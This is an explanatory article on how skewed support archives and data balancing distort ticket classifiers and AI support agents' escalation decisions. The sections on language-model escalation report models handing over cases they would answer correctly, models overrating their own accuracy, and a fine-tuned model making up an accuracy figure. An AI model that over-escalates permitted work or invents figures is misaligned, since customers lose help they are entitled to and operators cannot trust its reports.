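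Selection can skew an archive even within one kind of case. Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company about their bills. Of these, 100 have a dispute, and 80 of them write angrily. The other 900 have a routine question, and 90 of them write angrily. A chatbot answers all the calm routine questions, so the archive of human-handled cases keeps all 100 disputes but only the 90 angry routine questions.

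| Message | True share of disputes | Share in the archive | After the odds formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 47% | 47% | 8% |
| Calm | 2% | 100% | 100% |

The archive gives the right estimate for angry messages because it includes all of them. The odds formula then makes that estimate too low, because it corrects for missing routine cases even though no angry ones are missing. The formula leaves the estimate for calm messages at 100%, because multiplying the odds cannot change a certainty. A model trained on this archive would treat a polite question about a bill as certain to be a dispute, even if it were given the correct base rate.

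If the company records whether each customer was angry, correcting the estimates for angry and calm messages separately can work. In *A generalized approach to label shift*, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025) prove a version of the formula that applies separately within each level of a recorded feature. It assumes that cases of the same kind and level otherwise look alike in the archive and in deployment. For angry billing messages, the mix of disputes and routine questions is the same in both places, so the estimate correctly stays at 47%. For calm messages, the formula requires the archive to contain at least some routine cases. If the company had kept one in ten calm routine questions, the archive would contain 20 calm disputes and 81 calm routine questions, and the correction would recover the true 2%.

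Their work also shows that predictions can become wrong even when the base rate is unchanged. In their medical example, a disease becomes more common among older patients (from 40% to 50%) and less common among younger ones (from 20% to 10%). If the two groups are equally large, the overall rate stays at 30%, so the simple formula makes no adjustment. Similarly, disputes could become more common among new customers and less common among regular ones while the company's total stays the same.

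A changed base rate does not always require a correction. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) proves that the probabilities in a sample remain correct when selection depends only on what the classifier can see. If the billing archive kept every angry message and no calm ones, disputes would make up 47% of it, compared with 10% of all contacts. An angry message would still be 47% likely to be a dispute, but the odds formula would wrongly reduce that to 10%.

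Whether a chat enters a real archive often depends on what happened later in the conversation. Staff receive a chat because the bot failed to settle it, which nobody could have known from the opening message. The routine cases that reach staff are probably also more complicated than those the bot settled. An archive of human-handled chats therefore probably combines label shift with selection within each kind of case, in unknown proportions.

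A company cannot tell from the archive alone how skewed it is. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* gives two general ways to correct for selection, and both require knowing what kinds of cases were left out. In practice, the company would have to label a sample of the chats that never entered the archive.

### How long cases add to the skew

Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers must choose whether to average the prediction errors over all tokens, which gives long conversations more weight, or within each conversation first, which gives every conversation equal weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to a later stage of training that uses rewards, warns that the usual default favours length and that many people do not realise they are making a choice.

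Suppose 10% of cases run to 40 turns, the other 90% to 5 turns, and all turns are equally long. For every 100 cases, the long ones supply 400 turns and the short ones 450, so 10% of the cases supply 47% of the text. The ratio of long to short cases, one to nine, is multiplied by the eightfold difference in length to give a ratio of eight to nine in the text. Length can therefore compound an existing skew. If disputes make up 30% of an archive and run eight times as long as routine cases, they supply 77% of its text.

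Some developers compromise between averaging over tokens and averaging over examples. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) weights each training example by the square root of its length for documents of up to 256,000 tokens. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) uses a similar rule because averaging over tokens lets long sequences dominate, while averaging over examples encourages short answers. With square-root weights, the long cases in the example would count for 24% of the training instead of 47%.

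If a model trained by the token learned the data perfectly, it would correctly predict at the opening message that 10% of new chats will become long disputes, not 47%. Each case has only one first reply, however long it goes on, so 90% of the first replies in the training data still come from short cases.

Averaging by conversation distorts training on first replies. The first reply in a 40-turn case gets one-eighth the weight of the first reply in a 5-turn case, and long cases account for only 1.4% of that training. A developer who chose this method to reduce the influence of disputes could end up with an agent that fails to anticipate them.

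These figures apply to an ideal learner. Real models have limited capacity and carry habits from one context to another, so a model might become apologetic or defensive in ordinary chats if half its training text is drawn-out arguments. This is conjecture, since the arithmetic shows how much text each kind of case supplies but not what a model will infer from it.

### Where an archive's frequencies can enter an agent

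A general language model has tendencies before a company shows it any records. Iqbal and colleagues estimate a model's "implicit prior" by averaging its predictions over a sample of messages. On sentences from financial news, Jev gave neutral sentiment an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the sentences were neutral. The skew in an archive therefore adds to or partly cancels a bias the model may already have.

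Fine-tuning has the clearest theoretical link to frequencies in the training data. The standard training objective is lowest when the model's probabilities match those frequencies in each context, but a short round of fine-tuning on a few thousand tickets may stop well before that point.

The closest experiment tested a safety filter, not a support agent. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a language model to recognise unsafe messages from Taiwanese users, one on data with 7% unsafe messages and the other on a balanced set. On a test with 20% unsafe messages, the model trained on the balanced set wrongly flagged more of the safe messages (0.9% against 0.2%) but also caught slightly more of the unsafe ones (96.2% against 94.0%).

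Both differences go in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, but they are small. The test contained about 532 safe messages, so there were roughly five false alarms against one. The balanced set was also a seventh the size of the other, which could explain part of the gap. The prior odds in the two training sets differed by a factor of 13, so if the mix had any effect, most messages must have been clear enough to outweigh it.

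The effect of the mix can also vary by task. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) found that raising the share of negative reviews in a fine-tuning set from about 20% to 50% had different effects on different tests. The paper suggests that balancing the data may help a model detect toxic language, while keeping the natural imbalance may help on new tasks with a similar mix.

Companies that start from a ready-made model may also inherit the effects of how its developers selected training data. To teach customer service to its language model Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia simulated 16 conversations for each scenario. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the developers then dropped every scenario in which the simulated agent always succeeded or always failed. This concentrates training on cases from which the model can learn, but it also removes the easiest requests. It is unknown whether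 the model expects more difficulty from customers as a result.

Retrieval exposes an agent to the archive's case frequencies through the search results. Suppose a customer's opening message is so vague that the five cases the system retrieves are in effect a random draw from the archive. If 30% of the archive's cases are disputes, the chance that at least one of the five is a dispute is 83%, compared with 14% if only 3% are disputes. Long cases can appear even more often if the system splits conversations into passages of equal length, because they have more passages that could match.

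Developers can choose examples in proportions that differ from how often each class occurs. *Network-informed Prompt Engineering against Organized Astroturf Campaigns* (2025) describes a system that looks for coordinated political messaging and retrieves equal numbers of similar positive and negative examples, however rare either class is. The examples help the model tell the classes apart, but their proportions don't indicate the base rate. A model that treated them as if they did would expect half its cases to be positive.

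*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) found that biased retrieved documents made a model's answers more biased, and that choosing a larger or better-aligned model was not enough to prevent this. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds that the order of the documents matters, and that the linear relationship earlier studies found with one document does not necessarily hold with several. Both papers concern social bias, so applying their findings to disputes is conjecture.

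Examples in the prompt have the best-documented effect. *BiasICL* (2025) gave image-reading models a fixed number of labelled medical examples, varied how many were positive, and found that the models diagnosed cancer or a collapsed lung more often as the share of positive examples rose. The relationship was mostly close to linear. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) also describes a recency effect, in which models favour the labels of the last few examples. A developer who pastes in ten past chats and puts three disputes at the end could therefore create both biases.

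*In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) offers a way to measure such effects by comparing what a model generates without examples to what it generates as the examples become more skewed. To apply the same design to a support agent, researchers could keep the customer's message fixed, vary the share of disputes among the examples, and record how often the agent apologises, asks for proof or escalates.

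If the agent follows a rule to check the tracking page before replying, or to send every refund above €100 to a person, the archive's mix of cases does not affect that step. Telling the agent how rare disputes are may be less reliable. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4, now an old model, neglected base rates about as often as people do. It also cites evidence that both people and language models do better with counts than with percentages, so "3 of every 100 chats are disputes" may work better than "3%". It seems that nobody has tested whether a sentence like that can offset a prompt in which half the examples are disputes.

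## Experiments with ticket classifiers and balanced training data

A ticket classifier takes a ticket, or figures about it, and outputs a score, such as the chance that the customer will escalate. It does much less than an AI support agent, but researchers can count its errors exactly. Several teams have trained such classifiers on real archives, and some deliberately raised the share of exceptions in their training data.

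### Why developers balance their data

If one ticket in 250 escalates, a classifier that never predicts an escalation is right 99.6% of the time but useless. Developers worry that ordinary training will produce a classifier much like this, so they often balance the data first. They repeat the rare tickets, drop some of the common ones or generate artificial rare ones until each kind is about equally frequent. An archive with 0.4% escalations then becomes a training set with 50%, which multiplies the odds of an escalation by about 250. In the earlier invented example, the selective chatbot only tripled the odds of a dispute.

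The best-known way to create artificial cases is SMOTE, which takes a rare case, finds a similar one, and places a new case at a random point between them. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues counted 34,416 works that cite the 2002 paper introducing it, more than 5,000 of them from 2025, in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026).

Balancing does not always add problem cases to the data. *Bug Priority Change Prediction* (2025) uses Apache bug reports, in which the rare classes include "trivial" and "minor". One of its pilot experiments doubled the number of trivial reports and increased the number of minor ones by half. In an archive of escalations, however, the rare cases are the exceptions, so balancing does add problem cases.

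The choice of measure can hide how many false alarms a classifier raises. *AutoGeTS* (2025), a system that generates artificial ticket texts, focuses on recall and balanced accuracy. It gives two reasons: client organisations want less manual sorting, and false alarms can easily outnumber correct flags when a class is small. Staff who receive the false alarms might also want to see precision.

Some developers keep the natural mix of tickets. In *Learning to Prioritize IT Tickets*, Lê and Ait Bachir (2025) trained a language model on about 26,000 IT tickets, of which 94.7% had the same impact level. They don't mention rebalancing in their description of the training. The model reached an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 78.5% across impact and urgency.

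### IBM's model for predicting escalations

The largest published test used IBM's support archive. IBM customers who were unhappy with a ticket's progress could have it declared a "critical situation", a costly hierarchical escalation that brought in managers and senior engineers. In *Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering*, Montgomery (2017) tried to predict which tickets would be escalated, using 2,557,730 ordinary tickets and 10,199 escalated ones.

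The model used thirteen figures about each ticket rather than its text. These included how long the ticket had been open, how often the customer had raised its severity, how long replies took and how many earlier tickets the customer had escalated. The figures described an escalated ticket just before its escalation and an ordinary ticket just before it closed.

Montgomery split the tickets at random into ten parts and trained ten models, each on nine parts, then tested each model on the remaining part. During training, the software reused each escalated ticket about 250 times to match the number of ordinary tickets. The test parts kept the natural mix of escalated and ordinary tickets. Dropping ordinary tickets instead gave similar results, but Montgomery wanted the model to learn from all 2.5 million of them and accepted the risk that the model would fit the 10,000 escalations too closely.

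| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated tickets | 8,153 | 2,046 | 10,199 |
| Ordinary tickets | 485,234 | 2,072,496 | 2,557,730 |

The models caught 79.94% of the escalations, with a precision of 1.65%. They raised about 48 flags for every real escalation, or 61 for every one they caught. A flagged ticket was about four times as likely to escalate as a ticket picked at random. On a test set with equal numbers of escalated and non-escalated tickets, the same recall and false alarm rate would have given a precision of 81%, which would have hidden how many flags are false when escalations are rare.

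The scores themselves were a separate problem. Montgomery, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *Customer Support Ticket Escalation Prediction using Feature Engineering*, treat the model's confidence as the ticket's risk of escalating, so a confidence of 0.88 becomes an "88% risk". If the scores were calibrated for the balanced training data, the prior-odds formula gives the risk at IBM's real mix:

0.88 ÷ 0.12 × (10,199 ÷ 2,557,730) = 0.029, or a probability of about 2.8%

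The 2.8% figure is an estimate because nobody published a calibration test for these scores. But the scores were certainly far too high for real tickets. The models flagged every ticket that scored above 50%, and only 1.65% of flagged tickets escalated.

An inflated score does little harm if staff use it only to sort a list, because the formula lowers every score without changing their order. IBM's support team in Victoria, Canada, tried the model for four weeks in a tool that ranked open tickets by risk, and it helped them focus their meetings on the tickets most likely to escalate. The tool also let staff enter their own risk estimate, from 0 to 100, next to the model's. Someone who entered 5 beside an 88 would seem to disagree sharply with the model, though the model's corrected score would be below 5.

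Montgomery and colleagues defend the false alarms by noting that IBM's analysts said they would rather give extra attention to tickets that might escalate than miss some that did. They also point out that the model cut the list of tickets to check by 81% while keeping 80% of the escalations on it.

Staff have to check about 61 tickets for each escalation the model catches, which takes about five hours at five minutes a ticket. That could easily be worthwhile if the warning prevents a crisis involving several managers. But the 50% cutoff on balanced scores also includes tickets whose real risk is only about 0.4%, and checking those is worthwhile only if preventing an escalation is worth about 250 checks. Montgomery and colleagues give no cost per escalation, and they advise other organisations to compare costs and benefits before adopting the model.

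A sensible cutoff can be low, as a calculation for another business shows. In *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, Roy (2026) used a public table of 7,043 customers of a fictional telephone company to predict which would leave. Roy assumed that a missed departure costs the company 24 months of the customer's charges and that an offer to stay costs $50. The cheapest policy was to make the offer whenever the chance of leaving exceeded about 4% to 7%. This assumes that every departing customer who receives an offer stays, which overstates how many false alarms are worth accepting.

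An AI agent that used the flags to decide on handoffs would have less reason to accept so many false alarms. It would pass 19% of its cases to staff, who would have to handle each one instead of glancing at it. At the €4 per handoff assumed earlier, each escalation caught would cost about €242. If a mistake costs €20, as in the same example, most of these handoffs would be over-escalation.

IBM's labels also made conflict look more common than it was. When a customer escalated one ticket, staff often marked that customer's other open tickets as escalated too. In a review of ten memorable escalations, three had low scores because a different ticket had caused the escalation. About 65% of escalated tickets shared their escalation with at least one other ticket. Some tickets labeled as escalated had therefore gone smoothly, and balancing reused each of them 250 times as well.

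The same review found that the model gave high scores from the start to tickets from customers with long histories. Five of the ten tickets came from customers with more than 200 closed tickets. All ten had escalated, but the researchers had not expected the pattern. They added figures covering only recent weeks so that a customer's whole past would not outweigh the present case.

The final version used 57 figures and a different learning method, which penalised missed escalations more heavily instead of repeating the tickets. It caught 87.36% of escalations, but only 2.79% of the tickets it flagged were escalations, with 8,331 correct flags and 290,681 false alarms. The same learning method with the original thirteen figures had caught 85.14% and raised 368,483 false alarms. Using more figures therefore reduced both missed escalations and false alarms, whereas moving the cutoff reduces one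 by increasing the other.

### A test on the text of tickets

Truss and Böhm (2024), in *AI-based Classification of Customer Support Tickets*, trained classifiers on ticket titles and descriptions from a German software company. They used Google's Vertex AI, a service that builds a model automatically from labelled examples. One dataset had 4,265 tickets, a mix they call imbalanced. They made the other by dropping ordinary tickets until a balanced mix of 3,443 remained. They trained each model on 80% of its dataset and tested it on 10%.

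The model trained on imbalanced data missed 99% of the tickets that needed escalation. The balanced model caught 84% of them and wrongly flagged 8% of the tickets that didn't need it. These results seem to strongly support balancing the training data. Truss and Böhm attribute the first model's failure to the "very small number" of escalations in its data.

Their own figures contradict this. They report a precision, a recall and an F1 score of 0.623 each for the first model. When every ticket gets exactly one label and the scores pool both labels, all three equal the share of correct answers. The model was right about 1% of the escalated tickets and 99% of the others. If *p* is the share of escalated tickets in the test:

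0.01 × *p* + 0.99 × (1 − *p*) = 0.623

This gives *p* = 37%. The same calculation for the balanced model, which scored 0.881, gives 49%, close to the 50% expected from equal halves. The dataset sizes also suggest a figure near 37% for the imbalanced set. If the balanced set had equal halves, it contained about 1,720 escalated tickets, which would be 40% of the imbalanced set.

The study compared data containing about 37% to 40% escalations with data containing about 50%, a difference far too small to explain the collapse. In the balanced test, the model flagged escalations at 10.5 times the rate of other tickets. With a base rate of 37%, a ticket it flagged would still have an 86% chance of needing escalation, so a model that had learned the same patterns should flag it too. One training run may have failed, or the dropped tickets may have been unusually hard to classify. Truss and Böhm do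 not explain how they chose which tickets to drop, and they tested each model on a different set.

The balanced model's results are also a poor guide to how it would perform where escalations are rarer. The next table shows the expected results for 1,000 tickets at several base rates, assuming that the model's recall and false alarm rate stay the same.

| Share needing escalation | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
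|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 40 | 91% |
| 37% | 311 | 50 | 86% |
| 5% | 42 | 76 | 36% |
| 0.4%, as at IBM | 3 | 80 | 4% |

At a base rate of 5%, nearly two flags in three would be false alarms. A company that knew only the results on balanced data would expect fewer than one in ten.

Escalation in this archive did not necessarily mean conflict either. Staff had labelled "Please install software" for escalation but not "Please install addon". The model classified both as routine, so its prediction for the first counted as an error. A classifier can reproduce such labels perfectly without learning anything about angry customers.

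Truss and Böhm also tested whether balancing the training data helps a model recognise what customers need. They trained two more models to sort tickets into the most used categories, such as repairs, phones and purchases. The model trained on 1,573 tickets in their existing mix misclassified 43% of repair tickets, 40% of those in the general "Admin" category and 37% of those about phones, most often as purchases in each case. A large "Purchase" category could cause this pattern, but the paper does not give the size of each category.

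Balancing raised the overall F1 score only from 0.874 to 0.886. The error rate fell to 10% on phone tickets, stayed at 43% on repair tickets, and rose to 80% on Admin tickets. The balanced test had only about 100 tickets across all categories, so a few tickets could account for much of these changes. Truss and Böhm found a more basic problem in the labels. Staff had filed software access requests under both "Admin" and "Onboarding", and changing the mix of tickets cannot resolve that ambiguity.

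### Effects on ranking and calibration in other fields

Neither ticket study measured calibration. Three 2026 studies in other fields compare models with and without resampling. They assess ranking and calibration separately, whereas a simple error count combines them. A model ranks well if it scores positive cases higher than negative ones. It is well calibrated if, for example, 20% of the cases it scores at 20% turn out positive.

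Intharah and colleagues reviewed the SMOTE literature and ran a benchmark on 636 combinations of dataset and learning method. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) studied ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes and death in intensive care. They invited the creators of several published models to retrain them, changing only the training mix. In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) tested two methods that combine many decision trees on five public datasets.

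All three used ROC-AUC to measure ranking, which is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. To measure the quality of the probabilities, the first two used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). Liu's main measure was calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Lower is better for both the Brier score and calibration error.

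| Study | Resampling tested | Ranking (ROC-AUC) | Quality of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intharah and colleagues | SMOTE | Better in 49.7% of combinations | Brier score worse in 74% |
| Andersen and colleagues | SMOTE, repeating rare cases, dropping common ones | Typically 0.002 to 0.010 lower | Brier score typically 0.029 to 0.080 higher |
| Liu | SMOTE | 0.850 → 0.867 | Calibration error 0.052 → 0.061 |
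| Liu | Repeating rare cases | 0.850 → 0.863 | Calibration error 0.052 → 0.064 |
| Liu | Dropping common cases | 0.850 → 0.839 | Calibration error 0.052 → 0.186 |

Balancing the training data barely changed how well the models ranked cases, but it usually made their probabilities less accurate. One model that Andersen and colleagues tested detects undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of the people in its dataset had. Repeating the positive cases until they made up half the training data left its ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, at 0.83, but raised its Brier score, which measures error in the probabilities, from 0.027 to 0.162. Assigning everyone a 4% risk would have produced a lower error, about 0.038.

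The damage depends on the model as well as the data. A second model for the same diabetes task, built with an automated tool, had a Brier score of 0.029 after the same treatment, only slightly worse than its original 0.027. In Liu's test on a dataset with 1.4% positive cases, repeating those cases raised the calibration error only from 0.008 to 0.010. Decision trees that can keep splitting may isolate the repeated records and leave the scores of new cases almost unchanged. IBM's model evidently did not behave this way, since it gave more than 480,000 ordinary tickets a score above 50%.

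Dropping common cases did far more harm on that dataset, raising the calibration error to 0.395. Only about 50 training records remained, and Liu attributes most of the damage to this small number, because a second model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But a balanced random sample is also made by dropping common cases, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the mix of cases.

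Liu also found that the prior-odds formula did not repair models trained with SMOTE. One method's calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.096, probably because artificial cases change what the rare kind looks like, which violates the formula's assumption of label shift. Repeating real tickets, as IBM did, fits that assumption better.

Resampling can still help in some settings. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark in which SMOTE raised average ROC-AUC for all four learning methods tested, in one case from 0.857 to 0.900. Later studies mostly found no such gain with stronger methods. Andersen and colleagues saw one clear improvement in ranking, from 0.88 to 0.91, after dropping common cases from a very large intensive-care dataset, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. They tried only equal proportions of common and rare cases, so a milder adjustment might do less damage.

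Many published results would not show any of this. Intharah and colleagues read 110 papers that applied SMOTE or similar methods to a practical problem. In 46 of them, the researchers had also resampled the test data, so the scores did not measure performance on the natural mix. Only two papers assessed calibration.

Resampling before setting the test data aside creates another problem, because artificial training cases may then derive from the test cases. Roy measured this with the telephone customers and found that about 36% of the artificial cases were blends involving customers in the test set, and that the F1 score for departing customers was 13.1 percentage points too high. Montgomery avoided this by balancing only the training parts.

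### How far the clinical results apply to ticket text

Rebalancing should shift a model's scores in the same direction for blood tests and complaints, but the size of the shift may differ. A wrong prior has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is in many clinical predictions, where two patients with the same age and blood pressure can have different outcomes. A ticket in which a customer demands a manager is less ambiguous. In the safety-filter test described earlier, changing the training mix moved the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

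The method of resampling matters too. SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between numerical records, so it can't be applied directly to written complaints. Developers can apply it to numerical representations of the text or have a language model write new tickets, as *AutoGeTS* does. Artificial complaints may be angrier or clearer than real ones, and a model trained on them would then learn a distorted picture of disputes as well as a wrong base rate. The clinical results for repeating and dropping records are a better guide, because these methods work the same way on text.

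Training a neural network on the natural mix does not guarantee good probabilities. Intharah and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which networks trained on data with many rare classes were more overconfident than networks trained on balanced data. They limit their own conclusions to tabular data, and Liu warns that neural models may behave differently. IBM's model, which used numbers about tickets, is more like the clinical models than a language model reading a chat.

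### One cutoff for natural and balanced scores

Most of these classifiers flag a ticket when its score passes 50%, whatever mix of tickets they were trained on. With IBM's natural mix, a calibrated model would reach 50% only for tickets with features about 250 times as common among escalations as among ordinary tickets. Few tickets have such features, so the model would miss most escalations. With balanced data, any ticket that looks slightly more like an escalation than an ordinary ticket passes the same cutoff, so the model would raise many false alarms.

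The SMOTE benchmark fits this account. Resampling improved G-mean in 83.5% of the combinations, but G-mean rewards catching rare cases at the chosen cutoff and does not measure precision. Resampling did not improve ranking overall, so the gain came mainly from flagging more cases.

Suppose a support agent should escalate whenever the real risk exceeds 20%, as in the earlier example where a handoff costs €4 and a mistake costs €20. At IBM's base rate, a calibrated model trained on the natural mix would score a case with that risk at 20%, while one trained on balanced data would score it at about 98.4%. With a cutoff of 50%, the natural model would escalate too little, keeping cases with a real risk between 20% and 50%, and the balanced model would escalate too much, handing over every case with a real risk between 0.4% and 20%.

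## Experiments with language models that decide whether to escalate

An AI agent states in words whether it will handle a case or hand it over. Unlike a ticket classifier, it usually has no explicit cutoff that developers can look up and change, so researchers have to infer its cutoff from its choices.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. The models predicted decisions that people had made: whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer preferred. A fifth task, included as an extra check, used ethical dilemmas about self-driving cars. None of the tasks involved customer support.

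Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read a scenario and made a prediction. The scenario included a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. In the second, the model saw its prediction and chose either to act on it or to pass the case to a person. The researchers varied the accuracy implied by the hint to see how reliable a prediction had to be before a model stopped escalating. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and calculated the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%.

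| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Cost of a mistake that would justify this cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 handoffs |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 handoffs |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 handoffs |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 handoffs |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 handoffs |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 handoffs |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

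A higher crossing point means more escalation. The paper's introduction says the opposite, but its definitions and results are clear. A crossing point above 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even at perfect accuracy, so the model would escalate most cases that it was certain to get right.

The last column applies the cost threshold described earlier. The basic prompt did not mention costs, so most of these cutoffs would be right for some company, depending on its costs. If a mistake costs as much as five handoffs, the right cutoff is 80%. At that cutoff, GPT-5-nano would escalate too often, GPT-5-mini would act on many predictions it should escalate, and Qwen3.5-397B would be about right by chance.

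Several of these models escalated heavily even though nobody had trained them on a support archive for the test. A company whose agent hands over too many chats therefore can't conclude that its archive is the cause until it has tried the same model without the archive. Comparing agents built on different models won't settle the question, because the two GPT-5 models alone differ by 38 percentage points.

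The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy. They removed the hint, measured how often the model escalated, and found the stated accuracy that had produced the same escalation rate. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%), this estimate was higher than the model's real accuracy. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

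Overconfidence should make a model escalate too little, but a model can be overconfident and still lean towards escalating. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy, yet it had one of the strongest tendencies to escalate rather than act. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy, 80%, was close to the real 78% only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments. These estimates are indirect, however, and some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased, so one rate could match several accuracies.

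### Teaching a model when to escalate

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct two of the models. They told the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right cutoff for answering, and let them reason longer before deciding. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the best choice under that ratio.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
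|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. More reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less often, so it acted on too many weak predictions.

Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, calculated the expected loss from acting and compared it with the loss from escalating. The model made almost no mistakes after this training, even on the film task, which the training had left out. Without the hint, it still followed the procedure but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its decisions were then right only 48% to 68% of the time when a mistake counted as much as four handoffs.

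The training therefore taught the model to use an accuracy figure, which a company still has to supply. If that figure comes from a skewed archive, a model that follows the rule will escalate too often. Suppose an agent gets 95% of routine cases and 40% of disputes right. Its accuracy is 78.5% on an archive with 30% disputes, but about 93% on live chats with 3% disputes. At the earlier costs of €4 per handoff and €20 per mistake, escalating is cheaper only when accuracy is below 80%. An agent that relied on the archive figure for every chat would therefore hand them all over, at a cost of €4,000 per thousand chats. Handling them itself would cost about €1,330 in mistakes.

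### What support benchmarks show about over-escalation

*MM-tau-p2* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested agents on simulated telecom and retail customers, by text and by voice, and used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to grade the conversations. In some telecom cases the customer's SIM card was locked with a PIN. The agent could not unlock it, so it was right to transfer the customer to a person. Both graders sometimes counted the transfer as a success and sometimes as a failure, even when the conversations were similar and the instructions identical.

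The researchers rewrote the grading instructions to say which problems require a transfer. That settled two of the contested cases, but three still received split verdicts. GPT-5 accepted most handoffs, including some that the agent should have avoided, and in telecom voice calls its pass rates were up to 17 points higher than GPT-4.1's. A company that measures over-escalation this way could get opposite answers from the same chats, depending on the grader. Grading errors also fall mainly on hard cases, because those are most likely to need a person.

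Purwar and Choudhary noticed that agents became more likely to escalate when a telecom customer was vague, left out important details or needed several corrections. Their prompts discouraged premature handoffs, so the results do not show how often the models would escalate without that instruction.

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers and classifies their cases as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive. A separate component escalates cases when, for example, customers want to stop or seem vulnerable. In a test with set trigger phrases, this component had precision and recall above 90%.

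The paper doesn't give the share of test messages that needed a handoff. If half did, 90% precision and recall imply that the component wrongly flagged 10% of the rest. With the same error rates, precision would drop to 16% in a service where only 2% of messages need a handoff. The bank's agent also deals only with suspected fraud, scams and disputes, so the results don't show how it would treat someone asking for a new card. The archive affected the tests more than the agent, because the team used old phone transcripts to create simulated customers for other tests but relied on prompts instead of fine-tuning for the agent itself.

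Mazza and Levi (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested whether models can tell justified handoffs from unjustified ones. Under their rule, an agent should escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times. Of the 286 test dialogues, 143 met this condition. The small model GPT-5.4-nano judged 56% of the dialogues correctly with a plain prompt, little better than guessing, and 82% when a program broke the rule into simpler questions. The larger GPT-5.5 reached 89% without such help. Strong models can check a clear escalation rule fairly well. But the researchers chose the mix of dialogues, including 70 unjustified handoffs, so the results don't measure how common over-escalation is.

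The business records in Shi and colleagues' $\tau^\tau$-Bench are not well suited to studying a skewed archive. The researchers generated them from individual policy facts, such as the amount of a fee, and checked that developers could recover every fact. The number of transcripts about a dispute therefore does not reflect how often customers have one. The benchmark also has no second archive with the same rules and a different mix of cases.

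### Expecting conflict

No published test appears to measure how often support agents mistake neutral customers for hostile ones. Studies of related judgments point in both directions.

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague for billing an insurer for services he never provided. On a six-point scale, the model they studied most closely, Gemma 4 12B, rated the doctor's intention to harm the colleague 0.5 to 1 point lower than people did. Nine other models also gave lower ratings than people when the doctor made a report. Measurements of Gemma's internal activity gave no sign that it was concealing a harsher judgment.

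The difference was clearer when Gemma answered in its own words about a similar case at an insurance company. A wish to harm or embarrass colleagues appeared in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers and at most 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence indicating that the employee had a grudge, Gemma's share rose to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair instead, the share was 7% or less.

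This suggests that models do not assume malice by default but readily infer it when the text gives a reason. A retrieved ticket about an old dispute might give such a reason, though nobody seems to have tested this. The finding also may not apply to customer support, because judging a whistleblower is quite different from reading a message about a late parcel.

GPT-4o, now an old model, made the opposite error when asked to predict hostility. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) showed it the beginnings of online arguments, half of which ended in abuse. It predicted abuse in 73.6% of them, although the four examples in its prompt were balanced between the two outcomes. The form of the question may explain the difference, since Gemma could name any motive, while GPT-4o had to say whether an attack was coming. An agent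 that must check every chat for signs of abuse has a task more like GPT-4o's.

Predicting hostility is much harder than recognising it. In the same study, a small classifier correctly classified 95.5% of Wikipedia discussions when it could read the final, possibly offensive message. Its accuracy fell to 65.4% when it could read only the earlier messages.

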